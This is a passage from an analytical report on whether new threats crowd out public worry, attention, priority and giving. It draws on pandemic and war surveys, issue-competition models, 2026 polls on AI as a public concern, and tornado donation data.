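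The table gives some results from the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*. Each figure is the change in people's answers associated with a one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases, controlling for age, sex, income, education, ideology, city and date. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

| Threat | Worry | Thinking about it | Discussing it |
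|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +0.01* | −0.01* | −0.004 |
| Terrorism | +0.001 | −0.02* | −0.01 |
| The economy | +0.06* | +0.06* | +0.07* |
| Unemployment | +0.06* | +0.06* | +0.05* |

As cases rose, people thought less about climate change and terrorism but didn't worry less about either. They thought and worried more about the economy and jobs, which the pandemic was damaging. A finite pool of attention predicts this pattern, at least for threats unrelated to the new one.

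But the effects are tiny. If the logarithm is natural, a thousandfold rise in cases went with about 0.07 points more worry about climate change and 0.07 points less thought about it. These answers are therefore equally weak evidence that attention fell and that worry rose. The much larger fall in British tweets about the climate is better evidence that the pandemic reduced attention.

With case numbers held constant, the model's date term shows climate worry falling by about 0.001 points a day, or roughly a quarter of a point over eight months. (The coefficient is rounded, so the total could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.4.) That decline is larger than the rise associated with cases. Worry about terrorism fell at a similar rate, but worry about the economy and jobs didn't. The decline could come from the seasons, from people tiring of the same questions, or from a small finite-pool effect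 that depended on how long the pandemic had lasted rather than on the day's cases. So the study shows that climate worry didn't fall when cases rose, but not that it held steady throughout the period.

### Why anxious people can't settle the question

In the American survey, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 points more worry about climate change, after controlling for party, ideology and other characteristics. This correlation doesn't show that worry is unlimited, because it compares different people, while the hypothesis is about whether a new threat reduces one person's existing worries.

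Suppose that each person has a fixed capacity for worry *C* and that, once the pandemic starts, everyone spends a fraction *s* of it on the virus and the rest on the climate. A person's worry about the virus is then *V* = *sC*, and their worry about the climate is *K* = (1 − *s*)*C*. Across the population, the covariance of the two is

Cov(*V*, *K*) = *s*(1 − *s*) Var(*C*),

which is positive whenever people differ in their capacity. Take Amir, with a capacity of 8, and Beth, with a capacity of 4. Before the pandemic, both spend it all on the climate. Then each moves a quarter of it to the virus. Amir now has 6 points for the climate and 2 for the virus, and Beth has 3 and 1. Amir worries more than Beth about both threats, so a survey would find a positive correlation. Yet both have a strict limit, and both lost climate worry to the virus.

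People differ, or seem to differ, in their capacity for worry for several reasons. Some are anxious by temperament, and some follow the news closely and so hear about more dangers. People in poor health or with little money are more exposed to many threats at once. Some survey respondents also pick high numbers whatever the question.

Politics also seems to matter in the American data. Worry about the virus was much more weakly linked to worry about the economy (0.17) and almost unrelated to worry about illegal immigration (0.01). A general tendency to worry should have raised all three about equally. In the United States in 2020, the virus and the climate were both concerns of the left, and a survey's questions on party and ideology probably only partly capture that.

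Following individuals over time is a better test, since temperament changes little from month to month. Sisco and colleagues found that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, they also tended to be more worried about climate change. This is harder to reconcile with a limit. If a person's total worry is fixed, both worries can rise only if a third shrinks, perhaps one the survey didn't cover. Marasco and colleagues point out that a direct test would have to measure a person's worry about everything, and they doubt that anyone could do it.

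### Norway, where climate worry did fall

Gregersen and colleagues had the largest panel of the three pandemic studies, with 7,998 members of the Norwegian Citizen Panel. Participants answered "How worried are you about climate change?" on a five-point scale in January 2020, before Norway had confirmed any cases of the virus, and again a year later. This measured worry directly, unlike the British survey.

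Average climate worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39, among everyone who answered in each year, including people who answered only once. The drop was about 0.08 standard deviations, close in size to the one fall in the British survey. It was statistically significant for both men and women, but not for people born in 1980 or later. These younger Norwegians were no less worried about the virus than most older age groups, so they don't seem to have stayed worried about the climate by caring less about the pandemic.

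If worry about the virus had replaced worry about the climate, the people most worried about infection should have lost the most climate worry, as Amir did. Gregersen and colleagues could test this because 2,065 panel members also rated their worry about catching the virus and about a relative catching it. Worry about a relative correlated at about 0.2 with climate worry, but at only 0.03 with the fall in climate worry. Given the sample size, the true correlation with the fall is probably between −0.01 and 0.07. Even at the top of that range, and even if imprecise answers had halved the correlation, virus worry would explain only about 2 percent of the differences between people in how much climate worry they lost.

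This is the most direct evidence from the pandemic against the hypothesis, because it tests the mechanism as well as the average. But Norway had few deaths, and respondents were not very worried about infection, particularly their own. By January 2021, after several waves, some may have grown numb to a danger that had frightened them the previous spring. Gregersen and colleagues also did not measure other worries the pandemic caused, such as losing a job. They suggest that the limit could have worked the other way, leaving people who were already very worried about the climate with little capacity to worry about the virus.

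The fall didn't last, whatever caused it. Gregersen and colleagues cite surveys from the second half of 2021 in which worry about climate change reached record levels in several countries, including Norway.

### What defenders of the hypothesis can reply

Any connection people made between the virus and climate change can't be the main reason that the expected fall in worry failed to appear. Both were global threats about which scientists gave warnings and governments made rules, so fear of one could feed fear of the other and hide a limit on worry, which would make the virus a poor test. But Sisco and colleagues asked people how similar they thought the two were, and found that perceived similarity didn't fully explain why the worries rose together. Terrorism is a better check, since it has little in common with a virus. As cases rose, people thought less about terrorism, but their worry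 about it didn't change. The downward drift over the whole period still leaves some room for the objection.

Evensen and colleagues offer a more interesting defence. They suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade since the financial crisis. Opinions become more stable as people grow familiar with a subject, so a shock in 2020 might not have displaced climate worry as the financial crisis did in 2008. Norway's younger adults, who had heard about the climate since childhood, fit this account.

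But the defence gives up most of the original claim. If a worry can become permanent and new ones can still join it, the pool can grow. The limit would then apply only to worries that haven't yet settled. That would reverse the usual concern about an AI campaign. Worry about climate change would be safe from AI, but worry about AI, being newer, would be at risk from the next war or recession. None of the pandemic studies can test this, because they tracked established worries. Researchers would need to follow a recent fear through an unrelated crisis.

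Defenders can also object that five-point scales are too coarse to register a small loss of worry. A coarse scale can miss a small change in one person's answers, but the average of thousands of answers can still show it. If everyone's worry fell by a fifth of a point, most people would give the same answer as before, but those near the boundary between two answers would move down, and the average would fall. The Norwegian survey found a change of about a tenth of a point. Coarse answers affect correlations more, so the calculation for Norway allows for them. A more serious problem is that people may use the scale differently after a disaster, so that a 4 in 2021 means a different level of worry than a 4 in 2019.

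Attention may also fall first and worry later, as the psychologist Leaf Van Boven argues in University of Colorado Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). In his view, people judge a risk largely by how it feels at the moment, so a threat seems smaller when they are too distracted to notice it. The finite pool of attention would then be a cause of lost worry rather than a rival explanation. The timing gives this only limited support, because by January 2021, after ten months of distraction, Norwegians' climate worry had fallen by less than a tenth of a point. A longer crisis might have had a larger effect.

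### War in Europe

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 provided a second test, with a threat much less like climate change. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compared surveys of the 27 European Union countries from January 2022 and the following autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 countries, stayed the same in eight and fell in none. The summer between the surveys was exceptionally hot and dry in much of Europe, which may explain the rise. The rise was slightly smaller in countries closer to the fighting. The war may have held back some of the worry caused by the heat there, which would be a weak finite-pool effect, but differences in the weather could also explain the pattern.

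If a new fear reduces an old one, the effect should be clearest in people living through a war. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) uses a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from September and October 2023. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much the war had changed their lives and said how worried they were about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Just over half answered 10 for the war. Of these, 56 percent were highly worried about extreme weather, compared with 40 percent of those who answered 6 to 9 and 44 percent of those who answered 5 or less.

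Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe the worst-affected group as 2.35 times more likely than the least affected to be highly worried. That figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for age, sex and region, and it makes the gap between 56 and 44 percent sound larger than it is. They suggest that severe trauma destroys people's confidence that the world is safe, which makes other disasters easier to imagine. On their account, a milder experience of war isn't enough to do this, which would explain why the middle group was no more worried than the least affected.

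The data fit another explanation equally well: people who answer 10 out of 10 to one question may also tend to answer "very worried" to another. Without a survey of the same people before the war, nobody can tell how worried they already were. Some may also have been thinking of damage from the war itself, such as the destruction of the Kakhovka dam a few months earlier. Nearly half the sample worried about the climate, so the survey is good evidence that people can do so during a war, but much weaker evidence that the war increased their worry.

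Other findings on war are mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after one about the climate alone. In another experiment, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war didn't reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. Both experiments measured support for policies rather than worry. A person who is just as worried as before may back a climate policy less because the government now has to pay for weapons.

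### Inflation, and polls that limit the number of worries

The price rises that accompanied the war should have repeated the effect attributed to the 2008 crisis. GlobeScan's *Climate Change Second-Only to War as Global Concern* (2022) reported that climate change was still the second greatest concern worldwide, despite the rising cost of living. In an Ipsos survey the same autumn, inflation came first, and climate change was one of several other major concerns (Torkington, 2022). By 2025, climate change had fallen sharply behind war and living costs in Ipsos's research, according to Sustainability Magazine's *Ipsos* (2025).

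Rankings like these don't show whether people worry less about climate change. The same problem affects a study by Marasco and colleagues of how worries interact. They analysed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019, and found that growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, but growing environmental concern often increased economic concern. They proposed a "pyramid of worries", with the economy at the base and the environment at the top, where other worries can most easily displace it.

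Their surveys, however, let people name only the two most important issues they were facing. Marasco and colleagues grouped the answers into categories and calculated each category's share of the total. They then described how the shares change with equations that biologists use for competing species. If *P*ᵢ is the share of category *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the rate at which its appeal to respondents is growing, then

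d*P*ᵢ/d*t* = *g*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(1 − *P*ᵢ) − Σ *g*ₕ*P*ₕ*P*ᵢ,

where the sum covers all the other categories. Suppose the economy has half of the answers and its appeal is growing at a rate of 0.2 a year. The environment has a tenth, and its appeal isn't changing, nor is that of any other category. The environment's share then falls at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one percentage point a year. Marasco and colleagues would classify this as a finite-pool effect of the economy on the environment, although in the example nobody has become any less worried about the environment.

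## Priority: why many people can fear AI and few rank it first

In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same month, 1 percent named technology as the country's most important problem, according to the monthly table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

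Someone can be very worried about AI and still name the price of food as their top issue, so a campaigner can't conclude from the second figure alone that the public has no concern left for AI.

### How pollsters ask about priority

Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list, so people can name only what comes to mind. Gallup then sorts the answers into categories such as "High cost of living/Inflation".

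This format mostly records each person's top concern. Suppose 100 voters all rate their concern about prices at 8 out of 10 and their concern about AI at 5. None of them names AI, and none would even if a year of alarming news raised every AI rating to 7.9. At 8.1, all 100 would name it. Real voters differ, so the change would be more gradual, but the share naming AI could stay near zero for years while concern about it grew.

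Other pollsters use looser formats. In December 2025, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on (AP-NORC, *2026*, 2025). The Pew Research Center asks people to judge each problem separately, so they can call every problem very big. The shares of Americans who called health care costs and the budget deficit very big problems both rose in the year to April 2026 (Shepard, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, 2026).

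### A negative correlation without any rivalry

When people may choose only one issue, the shares add up to 100 percent, so issues appear to compete for concern even if nobody's concern is limited.

Suppose there are *k* issues with shares *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, and the issues are interchangeable, meaning that every share has the same variance σ² and every pair of shares has the same correlation ρ. The total never changes, so its variance is zero. The variance of a sum is the sum of the *k* variances and the *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, so

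*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ² = 0,

and therefore

ρ = −1/(*k* − 1).

With two issues the correlation is −1, and with five it is −0.25. A researcher who finds an average correlation of −0.25 among five such issues has learned nothing about the voters, because random answers would produce the same average. A particular pair may still be informative. If two of the five issues have a correlation of −0.6, something probably links them, although some of the other pairs must then have correlations above −0.25 to keep the average the same.

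Letting people give several answers loosens the constraint, because the total *T* can now vary. The same algebra gives

ρ = [Var(*T*)/(*k*σ²) − 1]/(*k* − 1).

If *T* varies as much as it would if the issues were unrelated, its variance is *k*σ² and the correlation is zero. If *T* varies more than that, the issues tend to rise and fall together. But if people give about the same number of answers every month, the correlation is still close to −1/(*k* − 1).

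Gallup counts more than one answer per person, but the total across all problems stayed between 133 and 140 percent from January to September 2026. The variances of the monthly figures for five of the larger categories (government, immigration, the economy in general, the cost of living and war in the Middle East) add up to about 34 squared percentage points. If all the categories had moved independently, the variance of the total would have been at least that large, but it was only about 6. So a gain for one problem in Gallup's series still comes with losses for others.

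AP-NORC lets people name up to five problems, so someone who would have listed inflation and health care can add AI and keep both. The limit affects only people who would otherwise have named more than five. An issue's share can still fall without another issue displacing it. The share naming abortion or women's rights dropped from 16 percent to 4 percent in a year, which AP-NORC describes as a return to about the level before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

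### The deficit, the Gulf War and the recession

Zhu tried to measure competition between issues directly. Most researchers then studied one issue at a time, testing whether news about it made the public more concerned. In a preliminary test, Zhu found that this approach overestimated the effect of the news by 30 to 78 percent because it ignored the issues competing for the same audience.

His model divides the weekly change in an issue's support into gains and losses. Let *P* be the share of people who name the issue as most important and *M* its news coverage. For each rival issue *i*, let *Q*ᵢ be the share who name the rival and *N*ᵢ the rival's coverage. Then

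Δ*P* = *b* Σ(*M* × *Q*ᵢ) − *c* Σ(*N*ᵢ × *P*),

where everything on the right comes from the week before. Zhu called the gains recruitment, since coverage of the issue wins over people who had been concerned about something else. He called the losses defection, since coverage of rivals draws away people who had been concerned about this issue.

In an invented case with two issues, the budget deficit and a war, *b* and *c* are both 0.5. Last week 10 percent of people named the deficit and 20 percent named the war, while the deficit got 30 percent of the news and the war got 10 percent. Recruitment to the deficit is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3 percentage points. Defection from it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or half a point. The deficit rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. An issue with heavy coverage gains most when many people are concerned about its rivals, because it has more people to win over.

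Zhu tested the model on the deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. He measured coverage by counting stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on the evening news of the three big American networks. He measured public concern with 16 polls that asked what the most important problem was.

Public concern shifted between the deficit and the war in both directions. The recruitment coefficients were about 0.53 for deficit news and 0.47 for war news, both statistically significant. Concern shifted from the deficit to the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again when the American-led build-up made fighting look imminent. It shifted back to the deficit around the federal government shutdown that October.

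Concern about the recession, by contrast, rose when the news covered the deficit or the war more, and both effects were statistically significant. Zhu suggested this was because journalists covering either subject often speculated about the damage to the economy. News about the recession seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but neither effect was statistically significant (for the deficit, the coefficient was 0.045 with a standard error of 0.029).

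Zhu concluded that competition was still "the predominant norm" because four of his six relationships fitted it, but two of those four were not significant. If those two are treated as unclear, two relationships show competition and two show the opposite. This is weak support for a general zero-sum rule, though good evidence that some pairs of issues compete.

Even the two clear cases are less certain than they look. Zhu had only 16 polls, so he filled in most of the 48 weekly figures by drawing straight lines between polls. He then calculated his standard errors as if he had 48 separate observations, so they are probably too small. He also assumed that people moved only among his three issues, which accounted for just 40 percent of the answers, and he admitted that this assumption was unrealistic.

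Later users of the zero-sum idea should have taken Zhu's warning about his data more seriously. The data were national totals, and a process that appears in totals may not occur in any individual. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose the share of people naming the deficit falls from 20 to 10 percent while the share naming the war rises from 10 to 20. A tenth of the public may have moved from the deficit to the war, or the people who dropped the deficit may now name crime, while those who now name the war used to name crime. Zhu asked for studies of individuals to settle the matter, and the Bluesky study of the Iran war is one of the few that have followed people from issue to issue.

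### Six decades of Gallup polls

Thirty years later, Zhu returned to the problem with Tai-Quan Peng in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022). They analysed responses to Gallup's question from 1958 to 2020 and treated issues like species in an ecosystem, which may compete, help one another or coexist. They concluded that the American public's agenda was essentially competitive and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over that period.

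This stability is weaker evidence about how many issues people can hold in mind than it seems. In those six decades Americans acquired cable television, the internet and social media, and many more of them went to college. If any of this had increased people's capacity, competition among issues should have eased. But a question that produces about the same number of answers per person in every survey will also produce about the same amount of apparent competition in every decade, even if people's capacity had grown.

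The differences between issues are more informative, since the format doesn't determine which pairs compete. Peng and Zhu found that issues involving materialist values (such as economic and physical security) were more likely to compete, while issues involving postmaterialist values (such as self-expression and quality of life) were more likely to rise together.

Concern about AI could be materialist or postmaterialist. A worker's fear of losing a job to AI is materialist, and on this evidence it would tend to compete with concerns about inflation and taxes. An objection to machines making decisions that people should make is closer to a postmaterialist concern. A single category for AI would combine the two and might show no clear pattern.

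### Small groups who care intensely

National percentages also don't show how unevenly people care. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse introduced the term "issue public" for the people who pay attention to a particular issue. In 1990, the political psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that most Americans belong to only a few issue publics, and that which ones depends on their own interests, social identities and values. People who consider an issue personally important give it more weight when they judge candidates.

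In Krosnick's account, each person cares intensely about only a few issues. But different people care about different issues, so an issue public for AI can form without most citizens dropping any of theirs. It could draw on people who belonged to no issue public before, or on people whose jobs or neighbourhoods AI has affected. The limited-concern claim describes the average citizen's agenda, which may match hardly anyone's actual agenda.

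Such a group can be politically important even if it barely shows up in a poll, since one percent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people. Many others who care intensely about AI will name a different problem when they can name only one.

Ratings also have a weakness as a way to find these people. In October 2026, Gallup asked registered voters to rate how important various issues were to their vote for Congress. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. So some people who call AI extremely important say the same about nearly every issue. To find an AI issue public, analysts would need to identify the people who rate AI high and most other issues lower.

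### Issues that people learn about from others

Even a large issue public may fail to make its issue a national priority if almost all its members support the same party. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (Yoon and Yang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. The model has two equal groups, such as two parties, and two equally serious issues. People learn about one issue, such as the economy, largely from their own experience, and about the other, such as climate change, largely from one another.

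In the model, each group's concern about an issue moves gradually towards the target

*C*\* = (1 − *s*)*I* + *s* *f*(*X*).

Here *I* is how serious the issue really is, *X* is the share of other people who seem concerned, and *s* is how much people rely on others. The function *f* is an S-shaped curve that exaggerates majorities, so when most people in a group are concerned, the rest tend to join them, and when few are, those few tend to give up. Society then gives issue H priority over issue L with probability

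*P* = e^(*C*_H/σ) / (e^(*C*_H/σ) + e^(*C*_L/σ)),

where *C*_H and *C*_L are the average levels of concern in the whole population. A smaller σ makes priority respond more sharply to the difference between them.

A simplified case with Yoon and Yang's baseline values shows the effect. *I* is 0.75 for both issues, σ is 0.25, and *s* is 0.9 for the climate and 0.4 for the economy. Suppose people learn only from their own group and copy its majority completely, so that *f* is either 1 or 0. If most of the first group is concerned about the climate and most of the second is not, concern settles at 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 = 0.975 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. The average is 0.525, a slight majority. If most people in both groups are concerned about the economy, that concern settles at 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.85 in each. Under the formula, the climate then has only a 21 percent chance of taking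 priority.

Climate gets less priority in this example because the groups are divided. If both groups were mostly concerned about the climate, average concern would be 0.975 and the chance of priority would rise to 62 percent. Learning from others can therefore raise an issue's priority as well as lower it. In the full model, a little more contact between divided groups changes almost nothing, but contact above a threshold brings them together. Priority also lags when a problem worsens slowly, because people keep copying the low concern of earlier years. When both issues are less serious, the bias reverses, and the socially learned issue gets too much priority.

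Yoon and Yang chose the parameters to illustrate these patterns, not to fit data. They designed the model for issues that conflict directly, as when cutting emissions slows growth. They suggest that it may also apply to unrelated issues because attention is limited, but they don't test that with the model.

In their survey data from 2007 to 2024, roughly 60 percent of Americans worried about global warming, but only about 35 percent considered it a top priority for the president and Congress, compared with about 75 percent for the economy. In years when the climate's share went up, the economy's tended to go down, with a correlation of −0.77 between the yearly changes. Pew asked about each issue separately and people could call both top priorities, so the shares didn't have to move in opposite directions.

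This is some of the best evidence that priorities compete, but it rests on only 17 yearly changes, and Pew switched from telephone to online surveys during the period. The economy itself may also explain the pattern, because when it improves, people have less reason to want it fixed and may feel more able to afford climate policy. That would be a sensible response to events, and it could happen even if people's concern weren't limited.

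AI resembles climate change in that most people can't check for themselves whether advanced AI might cause human extinction. But Americans are less divided over AI than the two groups in the example. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The 24-point gap between the parties is large, but the gap in the example was 90 points. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, also found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI, by far the highest figure for any of the 12 policy areas they covered. So party division is probably not the main reason AI ranks low, though it could become one.

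### AI in the polls of 2026

The figures for AI depend heavily on whether people consider it alone, rate it alongside other issues or have to choose a single issue. Several polls in 2026 asked about AI alone, including one by AP-NORC (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*) and one by Gallup (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Other AP-NORC and Gallup surveys asked people what mattered to their vote (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). The Economist/YouGov (2026) had people choose one issue from a list.

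| Format | Subject | Date in 2026 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Threat to human survival | 24–27 September | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI alone | Pace of development | Published 8 October | 64% "too fast" | Bull |
| AI alone | Data center in the local area | Published 13 May | 70% opposed, 48% strongly | Jones |
| Several issues allowed | Most important issues for one's vote | 8–12 October | AI 35%, Iran war 64%, economy 85% | EconoTimes |
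| Each issue rated | Importance to one's vote for Congress | 1–19 October | 30% rated data centers "extremely important", 47% Iran | EconoTimes |
| One issue, own words | What candidates should talk about | 6–12 July | AI below 4%, economic issues 29% | Daniller and colleagues |
| Own words | Most important problem | September | Technology 1% | Gallup |
| One issue from a list | Most important issue "for you" | 6–9 March | AI not on the list | The Economist/YouGov |

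The simplest reason for the differences is that people don't have to weigh AI against other issues when a poll asks only about AI. A person can tell Quinnipiac that AI threatens human survival and tell another pollster that health care is a bigger worry. When AP-NORC let people pick several issues that mattered most to their vote, 35 percent of adults picked AI. Its figures for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337 percent, so people named more than three issues each on average. This is evidence against the premise that people have no concern to spare, at least if concern means willingness to treat an issue as important.

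Polls on data centers show the same gap between opposition and priority. In May, 70 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area. In October, 30 percent of registered voters rated data center construction extremely important to their vote. The two questions measure different things, since people can strongly object to a data center nearby without thinking that Congress should act.

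Answers also depend on whether a poll has just reminded people of AI. Quinnipiac's respondents had just heard a question about AI and human survival. Gallup's had to think of AI unprompted, and perhaps many people who are concerned about it rarely think about it. An own-words question is therefore better for measuring how readily AI comes to mind, and a direct question for measuring what people believe once they consider it. A campaign that draws attention to AI may lead some people who already hold these beliefs to think of it unprompted, but we can't predict how many from either poll.

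Lists create a different problem, because people can't choose an issue that isn't on them. The Economist/YouGov's list in March had 15 issues, including abortion, guns and criminal justice reform, but not AI. In the same poll, 41 percent expected AI's effects on the American economy to be mostly or entirely negative. The poll's procedure also changed in June 2025, so an issue's result could have shifted then for that reason alone. According to YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*, people used to rate the importance of each issue first and then choose among those they had rated equally important. Since the change, they have chosen from the full list.

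Gallup's categories may hide some concern about AI. Gallup might count a person who answers that AI will put people out of work under "Unemployment/Jobs" rather than "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. In September 2026, 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The miscounting can't be large, though, since only 1 percent of Americans named unemployment or jobs in Gallup's September poll.

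The question's wording also makes people less likely to name AI. Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today", so someone who expects AI to become dangerous in five years may reasonably name inflation. Wlezien also distinguishes between an important issue and an important problem. A voter may consider AI very important but think it has caused the country fewer problems so far than prices have.

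In a survey by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm run by David Shor, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other (reported in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*). It also ranked above climate change, guns and abortion, which have had large, well-funded movements for decades. So a low rank doesn't stop an issue from attracting many committed supporters. In the same survey, nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI.

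An issue's rank also depends on how finely the pollster divides the other issues. If a pollster replaces a single entry for the economy with separate entries for groceries, rent, petrol and wages, AI may drop three places even though nobody has changed their mind.

People in politics seem to think about how voters rank issues. In a spring 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 percent put AI or data centers among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November, while 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). They may well have been right about which issues would come first, but a politician who knew only the ranking would badly underestimate how many voters want something done about AI.

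### Whether the Iran war pushed AI down

The start of the Iran war on 28 February 2026 offers a test of crowding out. Gallup's February figures make a good baseline because its interviews ended on the 16th (*Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*). The table shows the percentage of adults who named each problem in December 2025, February 2026 and later months. The December figures come from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

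| Problem | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| War in the Middle East | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Fuel and oil prices | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| All economic problems | 35 | 28 | 25 | 32 | 32 | 37 | 36 | 28 | 38 | 31 |
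| Immigration | 19 | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The share of people naming technology didn't fall when the war began, but it was already too low for this to be much evidence against crowding out. It was below half a percent in February and March, and reached 1 percent in April, when mentions of the war peaked. In a sample of about 1,000 people, half a percent is five people, so a few answers can decide whether the table shows 1 percent or less than 0.5. The war could have moved AI from third to tenth among many people's concerns without changing this series.

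Immigration looks more likely to have been displaced by the war, since the share of people naming it fell from 20 percent in February to 11 percent in April. But that share had also fallen nine points between December and January, before the war began. Gallup's figures can't show whether the people who stopped naming immigration in the spring were the same people who started naming the war.

Concern about economic problems rose, as concern about the recession did in Zhu's study of the earlier Gulf crisis. Mentions of fuel prices rose from almost none to 4 percent by May, and mentions of all economic problems rose from 25 percent in February to 37 percent. The war is a plausible cause, at least of the increase in mentions of fuel prices. In June, 67 percent of Americans told Gallup that recent gasoline price increases had caused them financial hardship.

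Yet in another poll, the war temporarily replaced the economy early in the conflict as the issue people most often called most important, and had done so by 9 March, according to Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026). Napolitan News Service reported that the economy was first again by 27 April. The two pollsters asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the results are compatible, because the economy can fall to second place even while more people name it, if another issue rises faster.

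The September figure for technology is also a poor test of how Jacob Coxon's resignation affected public opinion on AI. Gallup began interviewing on 1 September, a week before his post appeared, so some respondents answered before it was published. The polls from late September and October show that concern about AI was widespread by then, but without earlier polls using the same questions, they can't show how much of it was new.

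To find out whether the war made AI a lower priority, a pollster would have needed ratings of AI from the same people before and after the war began. Gregersen and colleagues had such ratings for climate change in Norway.

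## Action: whether time and money given to one cause are taken from another

Answering a poll takes almost no time or money, but giving an evening or a donation uses time or money that could have gone elsewhere. If Ruth donates to an AI campaign, she has less left for everything else, but she might cut back on a holiday rather than on her gift to the climate group. Causes compete for money only if people decide roughly how much to give in total and then divide it up.

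Some people may well move money from one cause to another. Economists use the term mental accounting for the habit of setting money aside for one purpose and treating it as unavailable for anything else. Someone with a charity budget of £200 a year would fund a new cause by giving less to an old one, even with thousands in the bank.

Suppose a campaign raises an amount *G* and the total that people give to all causes rises by Δ*T*. The share of the money that came from other causes is

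*s* = 1 − Δ*T*/*G*.

If an appeal raises £100 but total giving rises by only £70, other causes have lost £30, and *s*, the share of the money taken from them, is 0.3. *s* would be 1 if donors had a fixed charity budget, and 0 if all the money came from what they would otherwise have spent on themselves or saved.

In many laboratory experiments, people who get a chance to give to one charity give less to others. But participants typically divide a small sum that the experimenter has just handed them, so they have something close to a fixed budget. Surveys suggest otherwise. Nearly 80 percent of American households said that their gifts after disasters didn't affect their other giving, though people may not like to admit that they cut a donation. Records of what people actually gave are better evidence than either.

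### Donations after deadly tornadoes

Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used tornadoes as a natural experiment, because a tornado creates sudden need in a place nobody can predict. They combined the paths of the 327 tornadoes that killed someone between 2002 and 2017 with American tax records from the same years, which show the donations people deducted in each of about 27,000 ZIP code areas. On average, these tornadoes killed four people and destroyed over $50 million of property.

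They focused on donors who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path. People closer to it may have lost income, or may have helped with food and shelter that no tax form records. Their model was, in outline,

asinh(*d*) = β₁ asinh(*n*) + β₂ asinh(*f*) + controls,

where *d* is an area's donations in a year, *n* is the number of tornado deaths within 20 miles and *f* is the number further away in the same state. The function asinh(*x*) = ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1)) behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works when there are no deaths. The controls allow for permanent differences between areas, for national changes from year to year at each level of income, and for local trends.

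The estimate of β₂ was about 0.0028. This means a tornado that killed four people would raise giving in the rest of the state by about 0.6 percent if the state had no other fatal tornado that year. Deryugina and Marx calculated that each additional death increased donations by $2.21 million, with a standard error of $1.09 million. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly $0.1 million to $4.3 million, so there is good evidence that total giving rose, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Tornadoes in other states generally had no significant effect at these distances, perhaps because people hear less about them or feel less connected to the victims.

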